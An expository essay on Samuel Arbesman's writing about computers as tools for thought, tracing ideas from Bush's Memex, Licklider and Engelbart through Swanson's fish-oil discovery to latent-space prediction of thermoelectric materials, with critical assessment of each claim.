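# Samuel Arbesman on tools for thought and computers as partners in human thinking

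## The idea of the computer as an aid to thought, 1945 to the 1980s

Samuel Arbesman is a writer and complexity scientist, someone who studies systems with many interacting parts. Since the early 2010s Arbesman has treated computers as aids to human thinking and discovery. Arbesman took a first degree in computer science and biology at Brandeis University and a doctorate in computational biology at Cornell, according to *Samuel Arbesman*, a profile on the site of the venture capital firm Lux Capital. Foresight Institute's *Sam Arbesman* lists three books: *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012), *Overcomplicated* (2016) and *The Magic of Code* (2025). As of 2026, Arbesman's own site lists posts as adjunct professor and senior fellow at Case Western Reserve University, research fellow at the Long Now Foundation, and venture partner at Lux Capital. Lux invests in new technology, and in nearly eleven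 years as its Scientist in Residence Arbesman worked with founders in both AI and tools for thought, so the firm may profit from the fields Arbesman is hopeful about.

A tool for thought is a device, notation or program meant to help a person think better, not to do the thinking for them. In Thriving on Overload's *Sam Arbesman on the magic of code, tools for thought, interdisciplinary ideas* (2025), a podcast interview, Arbesman says that writing things down, as with pencil and paper, lays ideas out in space and preserves what short-term memory loses. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 304*, another interview about his 2025 book, Arbesman also counts the spreadsheet as a tool for thought, because it lets people work out how the world might have been.

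The phrase "tools for thought" was current by the early 1980s, when Howard Rheingold wrote *Tools For Thought* (1995), a history that gives much of the credit to J. C. R. Licklider, Douglas Engelbart, Bob Taylor and Alan Kay. Rheingold complained that journalists in Silicon Valley were chasing stories about teenagers in garages and missing an older idea, that people could use computers to amplify thought. Arbesman similarly complains that Silicon Valley is ignorant of its own past, but in interviews he starts the story with Vannevar Bush and Steve Jobs instead.

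### The Memex

Bush directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development for much of the Second World War, coordinating some six thousand scientists. In July 1945, in *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) argued that once the war ended, those scientists should make existing knowledge easier to get at. Part of the difficulty was indexing. A library files an item under a letter or a number, and the reader has to work down from class to subclass to find it. The mind instead jumps from one thing to the next by association, and Bush wanted a machine that could follow those associations.

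The Memex was a design for that machine. It is a desk with slanting screens on top, a keyboard, and some buttons and levers. It contains a library on microfilm, which holds tiny photographs of pages. The owner buys most of the library ready-made, as books, newspapers and periodicals, and adds letters and notes by laying them on a glass plate and pressing a lever to photograph them. Typing a book's code projects the book onto a screen. Another lever turns the pages, faster the further the owner pushes it.

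The essay became famous for the trail, which makes the Memex more than a quick filing cabinet. The owner names a trail, brings up two items side by side, and presses a key that joins them. The owner can then call up either item from the other, and can join further items to the trail. Bush's example is a person who wonders why the short Turkish bow seems to have beaten the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. This person finds a sketchy encyclopedia article, ties it to a passage in a history, and adds a comment. On realising that the springiness of the materials had a lot to do with it, the person starts a side trail through textbooks on elasticity and tables of physical constants. Years later, while talking with a friend about how people resist innovations, the owner calls up the trail, copies it, and gives the copy to the friend for the friend's own Memex.

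Bush expected the desk to be slower than the mind at following associations but better at preserving them, because photographed connections don't fade as remembered ones do. The person in the example therefore makes every link, and the machine stores it. Nobody built the machine, but *Life* magazine drew it as a heavy wooden desk. Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded* traces it to earlier experiments at MIT on the fast retrieval of business records, which Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register company helped to fund.

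Arbesman calls the Memex a thought experiment and, "if you squint a lot", a personal version of the web. He told The Jim Rutt Show that it guided later builders of such software. He keeps the Memex's idea of linking information. He told Thriving on Overload that many people in the early days of computing saw the machine as a way to manage large amounts of information or to step through it in a line, while another school wanted people to reach information through its connections, much as the brain does. Arbesman sides with the second school, but adds a qualification that Bush's essay lacks. He says people associate well but unsystematically, so a good tool should sometimes restrain the habit and make things more linear.

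### Man-computer symbiosis

Fifteen years after the Memex, computers existed but were slow to use. You wrote out a problem in full, gave punched cards to an operator, and came back hours or days later. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, argued that this arrangement suited problems someone had already formulated but left out most of thinking, since much of the difficulty in science lies in finding out what the question is. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander would spend a day formulating the problem and a day with a programmer, then wait a week for 47 seconds of calculation. The battle would have ended long before the computer produced its result, a sheet of paper 20 feet long suggesting a tactic worth simulating.

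Licklider's evidence that a closer partnership would help came from a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He had found no time-and-motion study of technical thinking like those done in factories for manual work. He soon noticed that he was mainly keeping records, so he cut the plan back. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and when a graph was finished he saw the answer immediately. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable and a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. Worse, he found that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work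 they would take.

Licklider admitted that studying only himself was inadequate. Taken at face value, the figure means that a machine that did all the preparation instantly would have let him think six or seven times as much in the same hours. It doesn't show whether he learned anything from the plotting and converting. Still, the fact that he chose problems by clerical feasibility is hard to explain away, and it suggests a loss that counting hours wouldn't measure.

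Licklider drew up a division of labour from this record and from a comparison of what people and machines are each good at. People set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, decide what counts as a good answer and judge the results. They also handle the very unlikely cases that no program covers. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data, runs simulations, plots graphs, looks things up, and does the other routine work that fills the time between decisions. It may also try to recognise patterns and judge relevance, but Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in those tasks. He called the arrangement man-computer symbiosis, after the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food. He wanted the term to exclude machines that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and automated systems that keep a few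 people only for the jobs their designers failed to automate.

He did not think the partnership would last. It was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", he wrote, since machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered uniquely human. He already knew of a geometry program that proved theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. So he conceded the distant future to machines alone and argued that the time before it would be valuable. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

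Given this passage, the division of labour describes what people and machines could do around 1960, and Licklider did not promise that either set of abilities would stay the same. The AI researcher Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads the passage the same way, as a case for a stage that may be temporary on the way to full automation but lasts long enough to be worth planning for. Karpathy writes that the split, with computers doing the busywork and people doing the thinking, held for more than six decades, and that computers had begun to take on some of the thinking in a general way only in about the year before that post.

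In 1962 Licklider joined the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run its funding of computer research, and he used the post to fund work on the idea. In the preface to Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990), which reprints the 1960 paper, Taylor credits the ARPA programme with leading to commercial time-sharing, in which many people use one machine at once, and then to computer networks.

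### Augmentation

Engelbart had read Bush's essay near the end of his time in the navy, and *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* credits it with setting him on his career. He set out his own plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the Air Force, and published a shorter version as a book chapter, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963). He defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purpose, and solve it. This could mean faster or better understanding, or a useful understanding of a situation that had been too complex before, and the same applied to solutions. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, designers and scientists, whether those problems lasted twenty minutes or twenty years, and he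 ruled out "isolated clever tricks".

Licklider asked which jobs to give to the person and which to the computer, while Engelbart treated the two as parts of a single system. A person working on a hard problem uses artifacts (physical things, from pencils to computers), a language (the concepts used to understand the world, and the symbols for them), a methodology (procedures and strategies), and training in how to use all three. Engelbart called the whole the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. In his view, the whole system writes the memo or solves the problem, and the way to improve it is to redesign any part that can change while watching how the other parts are affected.

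Engelbart's best example is an imagined writing machine, a fast electric typewriter that prints ordinary letters with a hidden code in the ink and in the shapes of the characters. When the writer sweeps a wired stylus along a line of an old draft, it reads the code and the machine types that line again at the current place in the new draft, much like copy and paste on paper. The direct effect is small, since it only saves some retyping. But because reordering is easy, a first draft can be a heap of thoughts in any order, and the writer can attempt a more tangled argument. Working notes are also easy to keep up to date, so the writer can maintain more elaborate files, which in turn support procedures the writer would not have attempted before. Engelbart thought of a person's skills as a hierarchy, with pencil strokes near the bottom and skills such as changing a policy near the top. A change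 low down spreads upward as the higher skills are reorganised around it, and then back down as the new higher skills draw on abilities that had lain idle.

In his 1962 report, Engelbart examined the effect of a tool by making it worse. He tied a pencil to a brick, wrote with it slowly and badly, and asked what sort of civilisation people would have built if they had never had a handier way to write down symbols. The experiment is playful, but it isolates the effect of the tool, because the brick makes writing harder without changing the writer's intelligence.

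Neither demonstration measures thinking itself. Engelbart said that his framework was tentative and that progress would need experiments, because no existing theory could evaluate the performance of the whole system. Taylor funded his work, first from NASA and then from ARPA, according to the Computer History Museum, which describes the work's goal as raising people's "collective IQ".

His definition also sets a different test from Licklider's. Symbiosis is worthwhile only while a person and a machine together perform better than either would alone. Augmentation includes comprehension as well as better solutions, so a machine that gave correct answers nobody could follow would meet only half of the definition.

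Arbesman does not mention Licklider or Engelbart in either of the two 2025 interviews. In the Thriving on Overload interview, Arbesman goes from Bush to a general remark about hypertext and then to the present. Even so, the ideas in that interview clearly resemble Licklider's and Engelbart's. Arbesman asks whether a computer can "augment" human memory and attention and offset their limits, and would leave people to choose, for now, which questions matter. That is close to the role Licklider's list gives to humans. These ideas had been common in computing for decades, so the resemblance is not evidence of borrowing.

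### The bicycle for the mind

Arbesman's preferred definition of the field comes from Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple. Jobs had seen a comparison in *Scientific American* of how much energy different animals use to travel a given distance. In the version that *summing up 82* reproduces, the condor was the most efficient, and humans ranked about a third of the way down the list. When someone tested a human on a bicycle, the cyclist was twice as efficient as the condor. Jobs took this to show that toolmaking amplifies abilities people already have, and he thought the personal computer did the same for part of their intelligence.

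Jobs compared the computer to a bicycle for at least a decade. Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as 'bicycles for the mind'*, finds the comparison in a talk from 1980 and in a two-page Apple advertisement, and retells the story of how Jobs and a colleague, Rod Holt, tried to rename the Macintosh project "Bicycle". The Marginalian (2011) dates the best-known wording, in which the computer is "the equivalent of a bicycle for our minds", to 1990. *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* (2022) points out that the condor was not on the magazine's list, though Jobs had the gist of the story right. Arbesman, retelling the story from memory in 2025, called the bird an albatross, "or whatever it was".

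Getting the bird wrong doesn't weaken the argument. A bigger weakness is that thinking has no unit of efficiency as movement does, so the chart's proof about bicycles only suggests something similar about computers. The image also doesn't explain how a computer would aid thought. When Arbesman offered it to Ross Dawson, the host of Thriving on Overload, Dawson called it a nice concept and said the question was how. Arbesman answered with Bush's Memex, the first mechanism for the aim Jobs described.

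Arbesman wants people who use software to keep doing the thinking, just as a cyclist still pedals and steers: "I don't want computers to act as sort of a substitute for thought." Arbesman enjoys thinking and wants tools that make for a better thinker. This reason would hold even if the machine did the job faster.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use Jobs's phrase as the starting point for a formal model of people who improve a piece of work step by step. In the model, a cognitive tool always replaces some of the skill needed to carry out the work. Whether it also makes a person's judgment more valuable depends on the type of tool.

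## Discovery with machines, and discoveries nobody understands, 2012 to 2016

Arbesman wants people to keep doing the thinking, which is easy when a computer only stores, links and displays information. Between 2012 and 2016 he wrote about programs that also produce conclusions, including some that people may never be able to follow.

The hopeful part of this writing starts from the volume of research. In *The Half-Life of Facts*, Arbesman describes "hidden public knowledge", true findings that lie unused in journals because nobody can read everything. *Half of the Facts You Know Are Probably Wrong*, Reason's review of the book, retells its example of streptokinase, a drug for heart attacks. A big trial in 1988 showed that the drug worked. Harvard researchers went back through the randomised trials since 1959 and concluded that scientists could have had a statistically significant answer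 in 1973, fifteen years earlier, if anyone had combined the published results. Carl Bergstrom, who reviewed the book for *Nature* in 2012, picked out this chapter and listed the remedies Arbesman hints at: innovation prizes, social tagging, systematic meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) and automated discovery programs.

In an essay for Slate in February 2013, Arbesman illustrated the last of these remedies with a simple example. If one paper shows that A implies B and another shows that B implies C, but nobody has read both, a program can combine them and report that A implies C. Arbesman finds this kind of limit exciting because people can write algorithms to get past it and make discoveries "in partnership with machines".

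### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The pattern comes from Don Swanson, a mathematician by training who worked on information science at the University of Chicago. Swanson called such conclusions undiscovered public knowledge, and in 1986 he published a real one about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold temporarily stops blood flow to the fingers, making them pale and painful.

Swanson came on it by accident. "In 1985, I was struck by lightning and have never recovered," he said later. According to *Découverte de connaissances dans les bases de données bibliographiques* (Pierret and Boutin, 2004), a popular magazine had asked him for an article on the Inuit diet, rich in fish and sea mammals. In the medical literature he found that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets (the cell fragments that start clots) less likely to clump, and affects how blood vessels react. Other papers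 reported that people with Raynaud's have thicker blood, platelets that clump more, and vessels that narrow too readily. No earlier document had linked fish oil with the disease.

Swanson could make the connection because he had both sets of facts in mind at once. This is in some tension with Arbesman's advice in *The Half-Life of Facts*, quoted in Reason, to "Stop memorizing things and just give up." He reasoned that people can look up any fact online. But someone who looks up facts one at a time has little chance to notice that two of them fit together, unless a tool presents them side by side.

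In a paper he wrote in 1986, Swanson regretted that he had no systematic procedure to offer. By 1989 he had worked one out, using Raynaud's as the example. The searcher scans the titles of papers on the disease for things that go wrong in the body, such as thick blood, then searches for substances that change blood viscosity and finds several, including fish oil. Next the searcher checks that no paper mentions fish oil and Raynaud's together, and finally reads both sets of papers closely to judge whether the connection makes medical sense. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes the original discovery in this tidier order, from the disease to the blood to the oil.

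The computer played a small part in the discovery. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson analysed the titles by hand. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) credits the discovery to a program called Arrowsmith, but Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) explain in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that their software grew out of a procedure Swanson outlined in 1991. So the best-known success of the A-B-C pattern came before the program Arbesman imagines.

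Arrowsmith's user picks two sets of papers, and the program lists the words that appear in titles from both, ignoring a list of about 5,000 uninformative words. It then shows the matching titles so the user can decide whether a shared word marks a real connection. Swanson and Smalheiser thought the ambiguity of ordinary language made it hard to automate much more than this. They designed their software to "enhance and stimulate human ability to see connections", which is close to Engelbart's idea of augmentation and, like Licklider's proposal, leaves judgment to people.

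Arbesman's use of A, B and C also makes the inference look safer than it is. In logic, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and no trial is needed. But in Swanson's papers, A only influences B, and B only influences C. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, or the oil might thin the blood too little to matter. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that their aim was to point out an unnoticed link worth investigating, and that joining two papers could not prove it.

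A trial soon followed. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules of fish oil or olive oil a day, without patients or doctors knowing which. They cooled the patients' hands in water baths, the coldest at 10°C, and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the eleven taking fish oil, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil. That difference was barely statistically significant, and patients whose Raynaud's was secondary to another disease did not benefit.

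Swanson wrote in a 1989 letter that the trial supported his main point, that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge. It does, though the result led to little in medicine. When Wren searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's fifteen years later, only five turned up. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and the fifth reported no significant effect in patients who had Raynaud's as part of another syndrome, which fits the trial's finding for secondary cases. Swanson's next hypothesis, that a shortage of magnesium plays a part in migraine, attracted much more research. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser counted more than twelve groups that had reported either low magnesium in migraine or an improvement with supplements.

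Possible links are easy to find. Pierret and Boutin estimate that the 12 million papers then in Medline, the main medical database, could form 72 trillion pairs. When Wren ranked everything connected with Raynaud's by the number of intermediate terms it shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th. On Wren's own measure, which favours more specific links, it came 1,512th. A researcher working down either list would probably have given up long before reaching fish oil, which Swanson chose because he understood what the shared terms meant.

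Later work has not removed this difficulty. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who build such systems, count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by their own group and a few others, and experiments have confirmed some of them. They admit that biomedical researchers make limited use of the tools, and they want the tools to explain why a proposed link is attractive. They also say that the further a hypothesis departs from what people already know, the more interesting it is and the less likely it is to be true. This trade-off would affect any such system, even one that replaces shared title words with positions in a latent space. The usual tests also don't show how well a system would do on an open question. Bekhuis (2006) points out in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that developers mostly check whether a new system can recover Swanson's early findings,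 so they know the answer in advance.

### Results without explanations

Whatever its medical value, the fish-oil hypothesis takes only a sentence or two to explain. In the Slate essay, Arbesman stresses that people readily understand such a link once a program shows it to them. They had missed it only because there was too much to read. Arbesman then asks whether a machine might also find something true that no human could ever understand, even with unlimited reading. Arbesman answers "Quite possibly" and offers three pieces of evidence.

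Arbesman's weakest example is mathematical. Many differential equations, which describe how quantities change, have no analytical solution, meaning no formula that gives the answer directly, so a computer has to work out the numbers step by step. Arbesman calls this only a hint. It is a weak one because a person can know what every term in an equation stands for, and why it is there, without having a formula for the solution.

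Eureqa, a program for finding patterns in large data sets, is a better example. Arbesman reports that it rediscovered fundamental laws of physics and also found "explanatory equations that no one really understands". The rediscoveries matter because a program that recovers known laws from data deserves some trust when it proposes an unknown one. But Arbesman doesn't say what the puzzling equations described or who had tried to understand them. Bergstrom had complained that Arbesman's enthusiasm in *The Half-Life of Facts* sometimes got ahead of the scrutiny, and the complaint applies here too. An equation that nobody has explained yet may only need the right person to look at it, as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's did.

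Arbesman's last piece of evidence is that computers have proved some theorems whose complete proofs no one person understands, "though we know that they are correct". This is the clearest case of trust without understanding, because each step in a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people or programs can check every step even if nobody can hold the whole proof in mind. But such a proof doesn't show that the theorem is beyond human understanding, because a group might together understand what no single member could, and someone might find a shorter proof.

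Arbesman borrows the mathematician Steven Strogatz's phrase "end of insight" for what such results may add up to. Since the Scientific Revolution, scientists have had theories that explain the world as well as predict it, and that period of several hundred years may be ending. Arbesman suspects that people have already made the easiest discoveries, but expects science that nobody understands to arrive only "in certain places and small bits at a time". In *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session with Reddit users, Arbesman (2016) traced part of the worry to an expectation that simple equations should explain everything. Such equations have worked well so far, but it isn't clear how much of the world they fit.

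### Naches

In the Slate essay, Arbesman gives two answers to the problem of discoveries nobody understands. The first is to keep looking for an explanation people can follow. Mathematicians, for example, can trust a computer's proof and still try to write a more elegant one that they understand. If that fails, people can still use the discovery in their technology and take naches in it. Naches is a Yiddish word for pride and joy, often in the achievements of one's children. Arbesman thinks people are entitled to some because they built the machines.

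Arbesman (2015), in *"Naches" from our Machines*, carried the second answer much further. The website Edge had asked contributors about machines that think, and Arbesman was less interested in whether such machines were possible than in how people would respond to them. The machines might be far more intelligent than people and think in ways "completely foreign" to human thought. Arbesman notes that computers already remember better and calculate faster than people, and are free of the irrationality that hampers human minds. Many might therefore see thinking machines as monsters, but Arbesman would prefer that people feel naches.

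The Edge essay builds up to this through familiar cases. A programmer can be proud of software that composes music the programmer could never have written. Fans take pride in their team's wins although they did nothing to help, and people are pleased when a compatriot wins an Olympic gold medal. Many are grateful for the iPhone and the internet without knowing how they work. When children do something amazing that their parents can't understand, Arbesman writes, the parents are delighted rather than worried. He doesn't repeat his advice from Slate to keep looking for versions that people can understand, so he relies more on pride in the Edge essay, where the machines are also much more powerful.

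Pride in a discovery doesn't help anyone check it, correct it or build on it. A programmer would be just as proud of a false equation until somebody showed that it was false. When nobody understands a discovery, people may have no way to tell whether the machine has succeeded, whereas a team's supporters know the rules and can see the score, and someone who can't explain a telephone can still tell whether a call went through. The fish-oil trial shows how much an explanation helps. The researchers chose fish oil partly because of its effect on blood vessels, so they knew to measure pressure and flow in the fingers, and they could separate the patients it helped from those it didn't. They would have known much less about what to measure or where the treatment might fail if they had only been told to give fish oil for Raynaud's.

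The comparison with children has a different weakness. Parents feel naches at a graduation or a wedding because they already value education and marriage, and they have usually spent years trying to pass those values on. Arbesman describes his imagined machines as "exceedingly alien", and he gives no reason in the essay to expect that they would pursue what their makers value. Having built a machine is not enough to justify naches, because if it did something ingenious but harmful, its makers would have grounds for shame and alarm.

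Arbesman's texts contain a partial reply about checking. People can sometimes establish that a result is correct without understanding it, as the computer proofs show, and they can test an unexplained equation against new data. In the Reddit session, Arbesman added that progress can continue with a "reduced understanding", because people can still build the machines that provide the models. He compares these machines with the instruments scientists have always used, but admits that they feel different. There is good reason for this, because a telescope gives astronomers something to explain, whereas Eureqa produces the equation that would normally count as the explanation.

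Arbesman said almost nothing in these years about whether the machines would share their makers' aims. The attitude he recommends in the Edge essay may suit machines that are benign but can't show it. When a Reddit user asked about the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass people and go on improving themselves, Arbesman replied that it might come, but slowly and not for many decades. He called this view "possibly emotionally-based". He was much more worried about technology that people already used and didn't understand.

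That technology is the subject of *Overcomplicated* (2016), in which Arbesman argues that even the people who build modern systems no longer fully understand them. He gave the Reddit users two main causes. Specialists know their own parts of a system, but the parts affect one another in unplanned ways, and engineers keep building on old code whose authors have retired or died. The philosopher Alva Noë, in KBIA's *Welcome To The Entanglement*, sums up the book's remedy as a return to intellectual modesty, together with a better appreciation of where the complexity comes from. Arbesman holds that understanding comes in degrees, so modesty does not mean giving up. Someone who partly understands a system can improve it, run into a bug, learn from it and try again. This answers the question of how people could correct a machine more usefully than naches does, and Arbesman grants that a solution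 people can understand is easier to debug. Noë asks whether modesty is enough. The book's examples include medical equipment that gave lethal doses of radiation while "correctly functioning", and in such a case people learn from the bug only after someone has died.

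## The Magic of Code, 2025: what tools for thought do and what AI adds

When Arbesman returned to tools for thought in a book, others had been trying to revive the subject for several years, partly out of disappointment. One attempt was *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019), by Andy Matuschak, who had worked on the iPhone's interface at Apple, and the physicist Michael Nielsen. They granted that the pioneers' dream had helped produce windows, word processors and interactive graphics. But they thought computers had changed thinking far less than language and writing had, and they saw little determined effort to do better. They wanted a medium that would let people have thoughts they couldn't have had before.

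Their own, more modest prototype is Quantum Country, an online introduction to quantum computing with 112 questions set into the text of its first essay. Readers answer the questions as they go, again five days later, and then after two weeks, a month and so on, with a shorter gap whenever they forget. The essay takes about four hours to read. Six rounds of review take about 95 minutes more, and by then most readers had correctly answered the average question after a gap of about 54 days. Matuschak and Nielsen admit that their schedule partly produces this figure, since readers might have remembered for two months with fewer reviews. So they also ran a small test in which 25 readers had to wait two weeks before reviewing eight of the questions, while 16 others reviewed them as usual. Accuracy fell from 91 to 87 per cent among the readers who waited and rose from 89 to 96 per cent among the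 others.

Engelbart never had figures like these for his imagined writing machine, but the figures measure memory rather than new kinds of thought. One reader, who had expected to be lost within ten minutes at a technical seminar, reported following it for 40 minutes or more because the matrices looked familiar. That is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than the invention of writing brought. Mark Bernstein, who makes the note-taking program Tinderbox, objected that writing was the wrong standard and suggested aiming for tools as transformative as bookkeeping or library shelving.

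In *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, Maggie Appleton asks why anyone expects these tools to be software. Her examples include maps, Hindu-Arabic numerals, the Socratic method, and the songlines of Aboriginal Australians, who remember laws and knowledge of the land by attaching songs to paths through the landscape. All of them are older than computers, and most are practices that people teach one another. The phrase "tools for thought" comes from a programmer, Kenneth Iverson, who used it for mathematical notation, and Appleton thinks the small circle of American computer scientists who took it up narrowed its meaning. In a part of the essay still marked as a draft, she observes that many online guides to new note-taking apps mostly teach techniques, such as keeping linked index cards, that don't depend on the app. This is worth checking for any such product,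 because users may credit the software with a benefit that comes from the habit.

Alice Albrecht trained in cognitive neuroscience and founded the start-up Recollect. In Lux Capital's *What AI Can Learn from Human Cognition*, an episode of a podcast that Arbesman hosts, Albrecht criticizes designers for reproducing the filing cabinet and the typed page on screen when computers no longer required either, and for now adding the same "summarize" button to everything. Albrecht would rather start with the person and then add the machine, using software that arranges information in space and adapts to each user. Albrecht concedes that the difficulty with spatial designs was always finding things again, and that companies have a financial reason to build one product for everybody. Albrecht also has a financial interest in this argument, because Recollect sells an alternative. Arbesman likes the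 idea of communities building tools that fit them, and suggests looking through old magazines and advertisements for abandoned designs that machine learning might now make practical.

### What the tools do

*The Magic of Code* appeared in June 2025. In it, Arbesman presents computing as a liberal art, as close to language, philosophy and biology as to engineering. American Scientist's review praises the book for assuming no knowledge of programming. One of the book's three main parts is about thought and includes a chapter on tools for thought.

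Arbesman starts from what people are bad at. They associate ideas unsystematically, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and get distracted. Arbesman told The Jim Rutt Show that nobody can go through everything they know about a topic as they would go through a filing cabinet, because they have to wait for one idea to bring up another. Albrecht complains that software is too much like a filing cabinet. That is compatible with Arbesman's complaint about the mind, since Arbesman also wants tools that sometimes restrain association.

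Most of the help Arbesman describes addresses one of these weaknesses. Written notes make up for a short memory, and links between notes make up for unsystematic association. Arbesman told Thriving on Overload that seeing information laid out and moving it around can also lead people to "think different thoughts". None of this does much about distraction, since the computer that holds the notes also delivers social media. In another interview, Clearer Thinking's *Do facts have an expiration date?* (2025), Arbesman agrees that with social media people have slouched into a bad version of computing.

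A tool can also let people try out alternatives, and Arbesman's example is the spreadsheet. Accountants had ruled paper into rows and columns for centuries. Matuschak, in an essay also called *Tools For Thought*, says the computer's contribution was the formula cell, which holds an expression that refers to other cells. Suppose a baker enters a price of $4, sales of 200 loaves and costs of $500. A formula in a fourth cell multiplies price by sales, subtracts costs and shows a profit of $300. If the baker then tries a price of $5 and guesses that sales would drop to 180, the cell shows $400. Other formulas can refer to the profit cell as they would to a typed number, so the baker can build a model of the whole business this way.

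On paper, each new guess would mean redoing the sums, so most people would try only a few. Jim Rutt, the host of the show, recalls buying an early copy of VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, and within minutes modelling a company in ways he had not managed with his own programs. The spreadsheet does the sums, but the baker still has to guess how many customers a higher price would drive away. This is close to Licklider's division of labour, and it suggests that Bernstein was right about bookkeeping.

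### Latent spaces and the jargon barrier

Arbesman thinks AI is starting to deliver on promises people had made for decades about tools for thought, mainly because of the latent space. In this space, a program gives every text a position so that texts with related meanings lie close together.

A biologist might ask which species connects most of the others in a food web. A sociologist has written a paper about brokers in friendship groups, the people through whom the others know each other. Another paper describes a new species of web-building spider. A keyword search would favour the spider paper because it contains "species" and "web". On a map with only two dimensions and made-up positions, the question could be at (4, 3), the sociology paper at (3, 4) and the spider paper at (4, −3).

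Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, compares the directions of two points as seen from the centre of the map. The program multiplies the matching coordinates, adds the results, and divides by the product of the two points' distances from the centre. Each distance here is 5, so the question and the sociology paper score (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 25 = 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. The question and the spider paper score (4 × 4 − 3 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.28. The program therefore offers the biologist the sociology paper, although the paper and the question share no technical terms.

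Real latent spaces have hundreds of dimensions or more, and nobody assigns the positions by hand. Word2vec, an early program of this kind, handles single words. It learns to predict which words appear near each word in a large body of text, adjusting its numbers to improve the predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up with similar numbers. "Iron" should land nearer to "steel" than to "organic", even though the program is given no definitions.

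As a postdoctoral researcher in network science, Arbesman saw the problem this might solve on an interdisciplinary email list. Every week, it seemed, somebody asked how to calculate some property of a network, and somebody else replied that physicists or sociologists had known the answer for 30 years. The people asking couldn't search for it because they didn't know what the other field called it. Arbesman says many of these jargon barriers are "just entirely eliminated" in latent spaces.

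"Entirely" is too strong. A word's position depends on the words that appear around it, so two fields that use different vocabulary around the same idea may still end up some distance apart. And a biologist who finds the sociology paper still has to understand it. Arbesman describes a more modest use to Rutt, asking an AI model for a technical term one can't quite remember. Once people have the right word, they can search for the papers and judge them for themselves.

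The email list is also an easier case than Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge. On the list, the question and the answer were about the same thing under different names, and closeness in a latent space should reveal that kind of match. Papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's syndrome are about different things, and Swanson's discovery depended on how they fit together.

### Predicting materials from old abstracts

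Arbesman's evidence that AI can find this harder kind of link is a materials science study. He told Rutt that researchers took the literature from before the discovery of a material with certain properties, and showed that an AI system could have suggested the material several years early. Arbesman didn't name the study, but it is almost certainly *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, by Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019).

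They trained Word2vec on about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. The program gave each of roughly 500,000 words, including chemical formulas, a position in 200 dimensions. Nobody programmed in any chemistry, yet the positions of the elements reflected the layout of the periodic table. Adding and subtracting positions also solved about half of the analogies of the following kind. If you start with the position of "ferromagnetic", subtract that of the alloy NiFe and add that of IrMn, the nearest word is "antiferromagnetic", which correctly describes IrMn.

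Because formulas and ordinary words share one space, the researchers could measure how close each material lay to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some lay close even though no abstract had ever mentioned them with that word or similar ones, and the researchers treated these as predicted thermoelectrics. For 7,663 such candidates, physicists had already calculated the power factor, one component of how well a thermoelectric performs. The top ten predictions had an average power factor of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

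They then repeated the exercise with older data, training 18 versions of the program, each on abstracts published before a different year between 2001 and 2018. They checked whether scientists went on to study each version's top 50 candidates as thermoelectrics. Within five years, these candidates were on average eight times as likely to have been studied as materials picked at random. Random picks are easy to beat, though, because most materials have no chance of being useful thermoelectrics. The candidates were three times as likely to have been studied as materials with a band gap, an electronic property that most good thermoelectrics have.

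The top five candidates from the version that used only abstracts from before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which the researchers count among the best thermoelectrics known in 2019. It would have made the list four years before scientists reported it in 2012. Scientists suggested two more of the five, ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄, about eight or nine years after they would have appeared on the list. Nobody had yet studied the other two, which contain toxic or expensive elements. Anubhav Jain, who led the team, told Berkeley Lab, where much of the work took place, that the accuracy was a surprise. Jain had expected the program to describe what people had already done.

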